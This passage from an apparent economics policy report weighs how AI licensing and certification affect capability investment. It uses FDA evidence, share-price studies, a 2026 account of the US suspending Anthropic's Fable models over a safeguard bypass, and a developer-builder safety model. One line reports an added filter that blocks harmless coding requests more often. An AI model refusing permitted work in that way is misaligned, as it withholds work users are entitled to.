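Here n is the number of new entities in a year, X measures prescriptions sold, P measures spending on doctors' services, and N is the number of entities introduced so far. X and P are averages centered two years earlier, because drugs took about two years to develop. The equation fit the yearly variation before 1962 well. For the years after, it predicted about 41 new entities a year, 25 more than were introduced, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. The shortfall in 1963 was only 15, perhaps because many drugs were already close to release.

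The main weakness is that the shortfall also includes the effects of anything else that changed after 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas's *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* lists several other possible causes. Researchers may have used up the easiest discoveries. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, may have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever the law required. Better science had also made safety tests more thorough and more expensive.

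Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where companies faced the same changes but didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They assumed that regulation caused none of the British decline, and still estimated that the American rules had multiplied the cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. Their comparison is better evidence than Peltzman's that the law reduced innovation, but it attributes much of the decline to other causes.

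At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA also objected that the decline had begun before the law and that the number of important new drugs had held steady, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. Peltzman's equation had already accounted for the earlier decline. Peltzman later replied that the FDA's choice of important drugs was highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the agency's list did show a significant change.

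Neither side measured investment. American drug companies' research spending rose severalfold while the number of new drugs fell. The companies might have spent even more without the law, but fewer products do not prove lower spending. A license for AI models could likewise reduce the number of models that reach customers without reducing research budgets.

The FDA's record also shows how unpredictable approval can be. Its average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Between 1968 and 1972 it approved no new cardiovascular drugs. Several FDA staff members told Seidman that this was because one official, who thought there were already enough drugs on the market, had the power to block new ones, a risk that companies could not have found by reading the statute.

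### Easier approval and shorter trials

Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied medical device rules that became lighter. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Makers of high-risk Class III devices must run clinical trials and spend $75 million on average to win approval. Makers of Class II devices must show that their product resembles one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average and takes ten months. Makers of Class I devices mostly just register, which takes less than a month.

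The FDA sometimes moves a type of device, such as soft contact lenses, into a less regulated class. Rogers compared these types with similar types that stayed in their class or moved later. The two groups had followed the same trends before the change. After a move from Class III to Class II, patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 200 percent relative to the comparison groups. After a move from Class II to Class I, patent filings rose by 40 percent. Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries or deaths.

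This design is stronger than Peltzman's because it compares products under different rules at the same time. But the FDA moved only established types of device to lighter rules, often because their safety record was good, so the results may not apply to products with unknown risks. Lighter rules also cut both costs and delay, and Rogers doesn't separate the two effects.

The effect of delay is easier to isolate in cancer research. A company testing a cancer drug usually has to show that patients live longer, so trials take more time in patients with a better prognosis. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gives two prostate cancer trials as an example. A company funded a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the US government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in patients with early cancer.

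Budish and colleagues found the same pattern in data on cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials were for patients whose cancer had spread, about 10 percent of whom survive for five years, but only about 6,000 were for patients with localized cancer, about 70 percent of whom do. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

Early cancers might get less research because scientists have fewer good ideas for treating them. To check this, Budish and colleagues looked at cancers for which the FDA accepts results other than survival, so that trials can be short even if patients live for many years. Among these cancers, longer survival was not associated with less research. Longer trials also discouraged privately funded research more than publicly funded research. Budish and colleagues estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of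 the longer delays. Their evidence is more about which projects get funded than about the total amount of research, since a company can move money from a slow project to a fast one.

Part of the reason is that a patent usually starts running when a company files for it, long before the product goes on sale, so a longer trial leaves fewer years of protected sales. European device makers face the same problem. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes an economic model in which up to three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices raised development effort for the EU market by about 13 percent. Budish and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the cancer result came from patents and how much from companies' impatience.

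### How far the medical evidence applies to AI

Some of this would also apply if AI developers needed a license before releasing a model. Slow or unclear decisions would make developers less willing to pay for building a model before it is approved. Developers would also have a reason to prefer projects that pass review quickly, such as a modest upgrade of a model the regulator already knows. Approval could reassure customers, as it does for drugs, and so offset some of the cost.

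The time scales are very different, though. The 20-month rise in the FDA's average approval time is longer than the 18-month commercial life of the model in the first example. A delay uses up part of a drug company's long patent, but the company still has the market to itself afterwards. An AI developer has no comparable protection, so a rival can take its customers within months. The developer can, however, keep improving and selling its older models while it waits.

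The size of the medical effects is an even poorer guide to investment in frontier AI. Many device makers can respond to lighter rules by filing for many small products. Frontier developers make a few very large models and mainly decide how much to spend on the next one, so a tripling of device filings gives no basis for predicting their spending.

### Share prices and AI rules

Some evidence comes from AI itself, but it concerns share prices, which reflect investors' expectations of profit and risk. A company's shares can fall while it spends more on capability, for example because investors fear an expensive race with rivals.

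ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy on 31 March 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. Access resumed on 28 April, once OpenAI had met the authority's demands, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared listed Italian companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe, before and during the ban. Italian companies whose business was more exposed to generative AI had stock returns about 8.7 percent lower than their European matches, according to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary of the working paper. The gap was 9.2 percent after controlling for industry. Young and small companies did worse than others.

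These losses look too large for the ban alone to explain. A company worth 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.6 percent of its value if it earned nothing for a month, and these companies could still operate. Investors may have feared a longer or wider ban, or other bad news may have hit the same Italian companies. Workers also seem to have adapted quickly. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. This result is tentative because *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) has since replaced that paper.

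After the ban, analysts based in Italy became 10.9 percent less likely to issue a forecast than foreign analysts covering the same company, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened. Some of the fall in share prices may therefore reflect poorer information rather than lower expected profits. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, the published version of the study, concentrates on the analysts. The companies studied used AI but didn't develop frontier models. At most, the results suggest that a sudden ban can hurt a developer's customers, which could eventually reduce what they pay for its models.

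*Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Shen, 2025) tries to separate hopes for AI from fear of regulation. Shen measured each company's exposure to AI by how often managers and analysts used AI terms on conference calls, then followed share prices for ten days after major events. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the most exposed fifth of companies gained 1.49 percent relative to the least exposed fifth. After President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, the most exposed fifth lost 1.84 percent. Leaving out small companies shrank the first gap, and leaving out large ones shrank the second. Shen concluded that opportunity matters more for small companies that are new to AI, and regulation matters more for large ones that already depend on it.

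Shen also found that large companies with high AI exposure had higher stock returns than standard risk models predict, by 0.67 to 0.99 percentage points a month, and interpreted this as compensation for regulatory risk. If investors demand such compensation, raising money costs these companies more, which would tend to reduce their investment. But the returns may also have been high because AI did better than investors expected. Option prices, which reflect expectations instead of past results, implied a smaller premium of 0.45 to 0.73 points. Other tests gave mixed or statistically insignificant results.

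The reaction to Biden's order comes closest here to testing the effect of regulation, but it is a single event, and the order created reporting duties instead of a license. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't publicly traded at the time, so Shen's study of share prices doesn't cover two of the developers that a license would affect most.

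## How investors responded to US action against frontier models in 2026

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, and its prospectus details the finances of a developer that the US government had acted against. In the nine months before the listing, the government told its agencies to drop Anthropic's products, declared the company a security risk and made it take its two best models offline.

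### From the February order to the August framework

The conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over a contract. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit use of their models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk", which also barred defense contractors from using the models on government contracts.

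The courts have disagreed about that designation. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its free speech rights, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The direct loss of business is small, because government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue (Mint, *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*).

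On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before sharing it with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. Under the text published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in the section on the framework authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

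Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable was released to the public with stronger safeguards against misuse, while only a small group of security partners could use Mythos. On 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals unless it had an export license.

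The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, because American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the country as an export. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Smalera (2026), writing for a marketplace in private shares, reported that officials had phoned Anthropic earlier that day and given it 90 minutes.

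A developer that had already verified its users could have kept serving Americans, so a similar order might cost less next time. It would still be expensive, because customers outside the United States accounted for more than a third of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

The government withdrew the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts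 export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its new model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it instead released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it.

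### Voluntary review or licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to de facto licensing because the president now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) also describes a licensing regime, with rules that officials seemed to be making up as they went. The administration calls the framework voluntary and says it restricted Anthropic's models because hostile actors might bypass their safeguards. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects mainly to a president using such power without a specific law, published criteria or clear limits.

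The administration has a reasonable legal case. OpenAI could have refused the request, and the disclaimer in the June executive order limits only the section on the voluntary framework, not the Commerce Department's separate powers over exports. But refusing would have been risky. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, and Fable had been offline for two weeks when OpenAI received its own request.

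The result is close to a release license with secret criteria. A company deciding what to spend on its next model can't count on a launch date until officials agree to one. Publishing the framework might reduce that uncertainty if it set out a test that developers could prepare for.

The size of the risk also depends on how serious the flaw in Fable was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the findings minor and argued that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The company later reported that several weaker models could produce the same results. More than 80 security executives and researchers asked the White House to lift the order, arguing that it took good tools away from defenders. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, however, said Anthropic had "refused to fix" the problem.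 Anonymously sourced news reports also mentioned a fear that a China-linked group might gain access to Mythos.

If the flaw was serious, a developer can reduce its approval risk by building better safeguards. If it was minor, any frontier model could face the same order, and spending more on safety would give less protection. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government had helped test them, but the order still came three days after the release. This suggests that the risk was at least partly outside the developer's control, though Anthropic is the source for much of this account and the government has published little of its evidence.

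### Prices and forecasts during the shutdown

Anthropic had confidentially filed for its initial public offering (IPO) on 1 June, days after raising about $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Several observers thought the shutdown would hurt the offering. Semafor said a company can hardly sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion when one of its key products is off the market. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, as saying that the government's approach had a "chilling effect" on research. He expected OpenAI to hesitate over its next release and foreign customers to look for suppliers in their own countries.

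The few available prices moved much less than these warnings implied. A contract on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, tracked what traders expected Anthropic's shares to be worth. It fell 3.7 percent to about $1,627 the day after the order, according to CoinDesk's *Anthropic's pre-IPO shares fall* (2026). It had traded above $1,800 in the days after Fable's launch.

A similar contract opened on the exchange Coinbase at about $1,728 on 22 June, while Fable was still offline. It fell as low as $1,560 the next day, but crypto.news linked that drop to losses on similar SpaceX contracts and to the unknown terms of Anthropic's offering. All these prices are weak evidence, because traders held only about $8.6 million of the Hyperliquid contract and Coinbase warned that the final share price could be 25 percent higher or lower than its contract implied.

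Traders also expected the shutdown to be short. On 17 June, prices on the prediction market Kalshi implied a 57 percent chance that Fable would return before 1 July and a 75 percent chance that it would return before 17 July. The small drop in the contracts is therefore weak evidence of how investors would respond to a ban they expected to last.

The forecasting company FutureSearch repeated the same forecasts before, during and after the shutdown. The results, from *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), separate the most likely outcome from the bad ones:

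| Forecast | Before the order | 18 June | After the order ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date of the public offering | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | November 2026 |
| Late end of the 80 percent range | May 2027 | April 2028 | 2027 |
| Median market value 90 days after listing | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | about $1.1 trillion |
| Low end of the 80 percent range | $750 billion | $627 billion | about $720 billion |

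FutureSearch's median estimates hardly moved, and it attributed the small rise in market value to SpaceX's successful listing that month. The low end of its estimates fell by 16 percent, then recovered about three-quarters of the loss. These figures are one company's judgment, and nobody had to trade on them, but the pattern makes sense because a power to suspend models makes bad outcomes more likely without changing the most likely one. Investors may demand a higher return for bearing that risk.

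### Customers and competitors

Kahn reported that more American companies began to discuss open-weight models after the shutdown, and that European customers were especially worried about relying on American suppliers. A company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so the developer can't switch it off, even if ordered to. But the best of these models are Chinese, so using them carries political and reputational risks.

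The number of customers who left is unknown. Those who lost Fable could switch to Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, without changing supplier. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. With growth that fast, a few hundred departures in June could easily go unnoticed.

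The government's request to OpenAI may also have protected Anthropic, because customers who lost access to Fable could not simply switch to GPT-5.6. The request delayed GPT-5.6 by 12 days, which would cost OpenAI $400 million at the $1 billion a month used in the earlier example of a late release.

Neither company stopped releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, in the same week that Fable returned. But both companies had paid to develop these models long before the order, so the releases can't show whether either cut its plans for later models.

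### Revenue and spending after the shutdown

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the February order and the Pentagon's designation. It also warned that restrictions like June's could return, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Tighter rules in Western countries could also help competitors elsewhere, according to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026).

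These warnings describe possible losses rather than measured ones. Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, and Anthropic listed 88.

Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Quarterly growth slowed from 144 to 47 percent. The June order was probably not the main cause, because nearly the whole shutdown fell in the second quarter, when growth was fastest, and Fable was available throughout the third. The order may still have contributed, because any customers who left in June would have reduced revenue over the summer.

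The direct loss during the shutdown was probably modest too. Anthropic's whole business brought in about $2.3 billion every 18 days at the second quarter's average rate, but the order removed only two models, which had been on sale for three days.

The blogger thezvi attributes the slower growth to strong competing models, customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models, and the data rules that came with Fable. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it admits that this policy hurts its standing with customers. To resolve the dispute with the government, it also added a filter that blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Measures like these make a model less attractive for as long as it is on sale, so they could cost Anthropic more than the shutdown did.

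Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose sharply after the order. They reached about $10 billion in the third quarter, more than the $8.95 billion for the whole first half of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. The company bought $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term deals, which cost much more than multiyear contracts. Those purchases were a main reason it made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

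The short-term purchases are the best evidence that the order didn't make Anthropic cut back. It probably agreed to most of them after the shutdown began, and a company that doubted it could sell its models would have had little reason to pay extra for immediate capacity. But only part of this spending went toward improving capabilities. Anthropic's customers wanted more computing power than it could supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so some of the new capacity served them instead of research.

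Anthropic's long-term contracts are a poorer guide, because it signed many of them before June. The contracts totaled more than $417 billion by early 2026. About 80 percent of the spending in a later draft of the prospectus either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The total more than doubled by the end of September, but the published figures use different definitions, so they don't show how much of the increase came after the order.

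Anthropic could also have kept spending for some time without new investors. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June, and had $70 billion in payments due in the 12 months from the end of September, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*.

### The November share sale

Anthropic's public offering succeeded despite the warnings in June. The company priced its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and the sale raised $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of that went to Anthropic before fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), and the company plans to spend part of it on computing and staff.

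Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available in Anthropic's IPO, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic closed its first day at $97.17 a share, which valued it at about $1.75 trillion, including shares it has promised but not yet issued. Counting only existing shares, its value was $1.27 trillion, still well above May's $965 billion.

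Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the offer price. Their purchases are weaker evidence of investors' confidence, because the buyers include Google, Nvidia and other suppliers that benefit when Anthropic buys more chips and cloud services, and some were fulfilling earlier promises to invest.

Estimates of Anthropic's value fell considerably before the sale, but apparently not because of the June order. In early October, after Reuters had reported the prospectus's warnings about the government, prospective buyers still valued the company at up to $2 trillion. They cut their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. The range dropped to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November.

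By the time of the listing, some investors doubted that revenue could keep growing so fast and worried about cheaper open-weight models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. The June order may have added to the worry about open-weight models by giving customers another reason to try them. If so, some of the political risk affects share prices through investors' concerns about competition.

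### Effects too small to see

Anthropic can't be compared with a similar company that the government left alone, because there isn't one. OpenAI had to limit its own release, and every American developer learned on the same day that the government could shut down a model. Chinese developers operate under different rules and sell to different customers.

Without a comparison, even a fairly large effect could go unnoticed. If the order had permanently lowered Anthropic's value by 10 percent, the company would have been worth about $1.67 trillion without it, compared with about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Investors' estimates of the company's value had moved by more than four times that difference in the weeks before the sale.

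The same is true of capability investment. Suppose developers came to expect an 18-day interruption for every new model. By the earlier formula, a model whose value steadily halves every year would lose about 3 percent of its revenue. The loss would be about 7 percent in the earlier example of a sudden decline, where a model earns $1 billion a month for six months and then $200 million a month for another year. With the earlier revenue curve, the best K would fall by about 7 percent with a steady decline and about 14 percent with a sudden one.

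If the order cut Anthropic's compute spending by 14 percent, the company would have spent about $11.6 billion in the third quarter without the order, rather than $10 billion. Its spending had just risen to more than twice the average of the previous two quarters, so nobody could detect a cut of that size from the totals.

The evidence counts against the strongest predictions, that investors would stay away or that Anthropic would sharply reduce its spending. It is much less informative about the effects of a long or permanent ban, which would also give developers more reason to wait before investing. Investors who bought shares in November had seen the government take a model off the market for 18 days and then negotiate its return, but they had not seen it permanently refuse a finished model.

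## How certification can raise a model's commercial value

Certification can increase investment in capabilities if customers will pay more for a certified model. They will pay more only if they learn something from the certificate that they couldn't easily find out themselves.

### When buyers can't tell which model is safe

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, average quality falls, and buyers offer even less. Hayne Leland applied the argument to doctors and other licensed professions in 1979 and showed that a minimum standard can improve such a market. A standard helps most when buyers care a lot about quality and sellers can supply it cheaply. Leland also warned that a profession that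 sets its own standard may set it too high.

Buyers of AI models have a similar problem, because a hospital can try out a model for weeks without learning how it behaves in rare cases. Suppose two developers sell equally capable models, one safe and one unsafe, and each developer has its own 150 potential customers. Of these, 100 are ordinary companies, and a safe model is worth $1 million a year to each of them, while an unsafe one is worth $600,000. The other 50 are hospitals and banks. A safe model is worth $1.2 million a year to each of them, but an unsafe one would leave each $400,000 worse off.

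If nobody can tell the models apart, an ordinary company will pay up to the average of $800,000, and a hospital or bank up to $400,000. Each developer does best by charging $800,000 and selling only to the ordinary companies. A credible certificate for the safe model changes both the price and the number of sales:

| Model | Price | Customers | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, no certificates | $800,000 | 100 | $80 million |
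| Safe model with a certificate | $1 million | 150 | $150 million |
| Unsafe model without one | $600,000 | 100 | $60 million |

Suppose also that making a model safe costs $30 million a year. Without certificates, the safe developer earns the same revenue as its rival, so it gets no return on that money. If it stops spending, customers will eventually expect every model to be unsafe, and both developers will earn $60 million. With certificates, safety brings in an extra $90 million, three times what it costs. The gain would be smaller if several certified developers competed for the same customers.

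The certificate raises a model's value only if an unsafe developer can't get one cheaply. If the unsafe developer could spend $20 million training its model to pass the test without making it safer, it would do so, and customers would go back to paying $800,000. Customers must also be able to find out when certified models fail, or a lax certifier could keep its good reputation for years. Incident reports could help if agencies publish enough detail.

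The test must also measure something that buyers care about, which may be the hardest condition for frontier AI to meet. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) separates accidents that harm a product's customers from those that harm other people. A bank will pay to avoid a model that leaks its data, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that won't help a stranger make a pathogen. The assessors in the FRONTIER Act would judge catastrophic risk, which falls mostly on people who never bought the model. Their approval would raise the model's price mainly if customers took it as a sign that the developer is careful in general.

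### Liability, insurance and regulated customers

A company that relies on a model may face lawsuits over the model's mistakes. In practice, according to Trout, courts judge negligence by comparing a defendant's conduct with the best practices of its industry. A recognized certificate could therefore help a developer or its customer show that it took reasonable care. Suppose a customer expects a 2 percent chance each year of losing a $10 million lawsuit, an average loss of $200,000 a year. If choosing a certified model halves that chance, the customer would pay up to $100,000 a year more for it. Some of this gain may be compensation that victims would otherwise have received, if the certificate makes negligence harder to prove without making accidents rarer.

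Disclosure rules can have the opposite effect. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn that plaintiffs and regulators may compare the reports that state laws require with what a company tells its investors and customers. Any mismatch could lead to a lawsuit, so publishing safety reports can increase a developer's legal risk.

Large companies rarely buy from a developer without general liability and cyber insurance. In late 2025, insurance brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from wrong answers or copyright violations. But very few policies mentioned AI explicitly, and insurers had begun to exclude it. If those exclusions spread, developers could need a certificate that insurers accept to sell to large companies.

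A certificate might also lower insurance premiums. Policies that cover technology companies for professional errors typically have annual premiums of 0.3 to 3 percent of the maximum payout. On a $10 million policy, moving from the top of that range to the bottom would save $270,000 a year. Few certificates would save that much, since premiums also depend on the insured company's size and business.

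Insurers can be credible certifiers because they lose money if they approve an unsafe product. American car insurers jointly fund a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. The insurer of American nuclear plants employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and bases premiums partly on their findings.

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, doubts that insurers would do the same for frontier AI without government pressure. Insurers could have the most effect on catastrophic accidents that harm third parties, but standard policies exclude many of these, such as failures of critical infrastructure. The largest developers can also insure themselves through subsidiaries, which have little reason to challenge their parent company. Even an independent insurer would struggle to set prices, because AI changes quickly, there is little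 data on losses, and most experts work for the developers. In other industries, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-checking that protects a company in court without making it safer.

Trout therefore proposes that governments require the leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophic risks, and forbid them from self-insuring. Ideally, the developers would set up a jointly owned insurer. At a premium of 10 percent, each would pay $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The insurance might make models safer, but it would mostly be a cost to developers, because it would mainly protect people other than their customers.

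Certification could also open up sales to banks, hospitals and other customers whose own regulators expect them to check their suppliers. If 50 such customers each spend $200,000 examining the same model, a single $2 million certification that they all accept would save them as much as $8 million. The developer could capture part of that saving by charging more for the model.

Companies appear to want access to regulated markets. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* (2026) reported on an analysis of disclosures by 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the companies that cited the AI Act, 47 percent were headquartered outside the EU, and the Act's influence was greatest where companies had the strongest commercial reasons to follow it. But a company may cite the Act as a burden, so these figures don't show that compliance wins customers.

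A legally required certificate adds commercial value only to the extent that customers buy more, or pay more, than they would without the requirement. A certificate that lets a developer keep $5 billion of European sales is worth $5 billion to that developer, but the developer would have had those sales if the law had not required a certificate.

Regulation can also shrink the whole market. Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, estimate that national and EU rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could together reduce Europe's productivity gains from AI by more than 30 percent. That estimate depends heavily on the untested assumption that the rules halve the AI exposure of the jobs and industries they affect. If the estimate were right, European customers would have less reason to buy even a certified model.

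### Standards for developers and for the companies that build on their models

Many customers never deal with the frontier developer. They buy from an application builder, a company that has adapted the developer's model for a task such as screening patients. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models how the two companies divide the work of making the product safe.

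The developer first brings the model to a safety level D. The builder then raises it to a final level F, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue equals F and the cost of safety work rises with its square. If the developer's share of the revenue is s, the profits are

developer: s · F − D²

builder: (1 − s) · F − (F − D)²

With an equal split and no regulation, each company does 0.25 units of safety work. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

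If the law requires the builder's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 that the market already provides, the developer can stop its safety work altogether. The builder must then do all 0.49 units itself or leave the market, and it stays because it still earns a tiny profit. The developer saves 0.0625 in costs and loses 0.005 in revenue. The rule therefore lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

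| Minimum standard | Developer's safety work | Builder's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the builder's product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer's model, 1 for the builder's product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the two companies in the model split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by almost a quarter at worst, while a minimum above 0.5 raises it. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum lowers safety in this model however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

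Standards for both companies double the safety level and raise both profits by a third. The companies wouldn't reach this result by themselves. If the developer did 0.5 units of work because it trusted the builder's promise, the builder would earn the most by adding only 0.25. The builder's profit would rise to about 0.31, and the developer's would fall to 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement. A legal standard makes the promise believable, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

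The simple version of the model covers only safety, but Laufer and colleagues also simulated nearly 50,000 cases in which companies invest in performance too. The best combinations of safety and performance came from standards that applied to both companies. In further simulations, companies invested in both safety and performance, and exceeded the required level of safety, when safety work made performance cheaper to improve, but they invested less in performance when safety work made it more expensive to improve. Nobody has measured which case applies to frontier AI, so these results give only weak support to the idea that standards raise capability investment.

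It also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. If they can't see the difference, higher standards raise costs but not revenue, and the gain in profit disappears. The two companies would then need a credible certificate as well as a standard.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that requiring a minimum amount of safety training does not backfire in a model with one developer and several competing builders. The developer never responds by supplying less. Each builder adds to the developer's safety training until more would not be worth the cost. Suppose each builder wants a total of 100 units and the developer supplies 60, so each builder adds 40. A required minimum of 90 changes nothing because the total is already 100, while a minimum of 120 makes the builders add more.

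The order of events probably explains much of the difference. In Tsoy's model, the developer does its safety work before it negotiates its fees, so skimping on safety lowers its fees. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on the split first, so the developer can cut back afterwards. Tsoy's order seems closer to a market in which customers can switch models or renegotiate, while Laufer and colleagues' order fits long contracts with fixed terms.

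In Tsoy's model, competition also makes builders spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because each hopes to take customers from the others. The developer may spend too little because it receives only part of the benefit its work brings to the builders. A moderate standard for the developer can therefore raise total profits, as in Laufer and colleagues' model. A very strict standard lowers profits and could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, so the results apply better to everyday errors than to the dangers frontier laws address.

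Frontier laws mostly avoid the weak standard that backfires in the first model, because they place duties directly on developers of general-purpose models. In the EU, those duties also apply well before the rules for high-risk applications.

### Share prices and the EU AI Act

If investors expect a regulation to make AI products more valuable, shares in companies well placed to comply should rise when a government announces it. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, tested this using the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. It compared share returns around the announcement across companies that did different amounts of business in the EU and hired for AI jobs at different rates.

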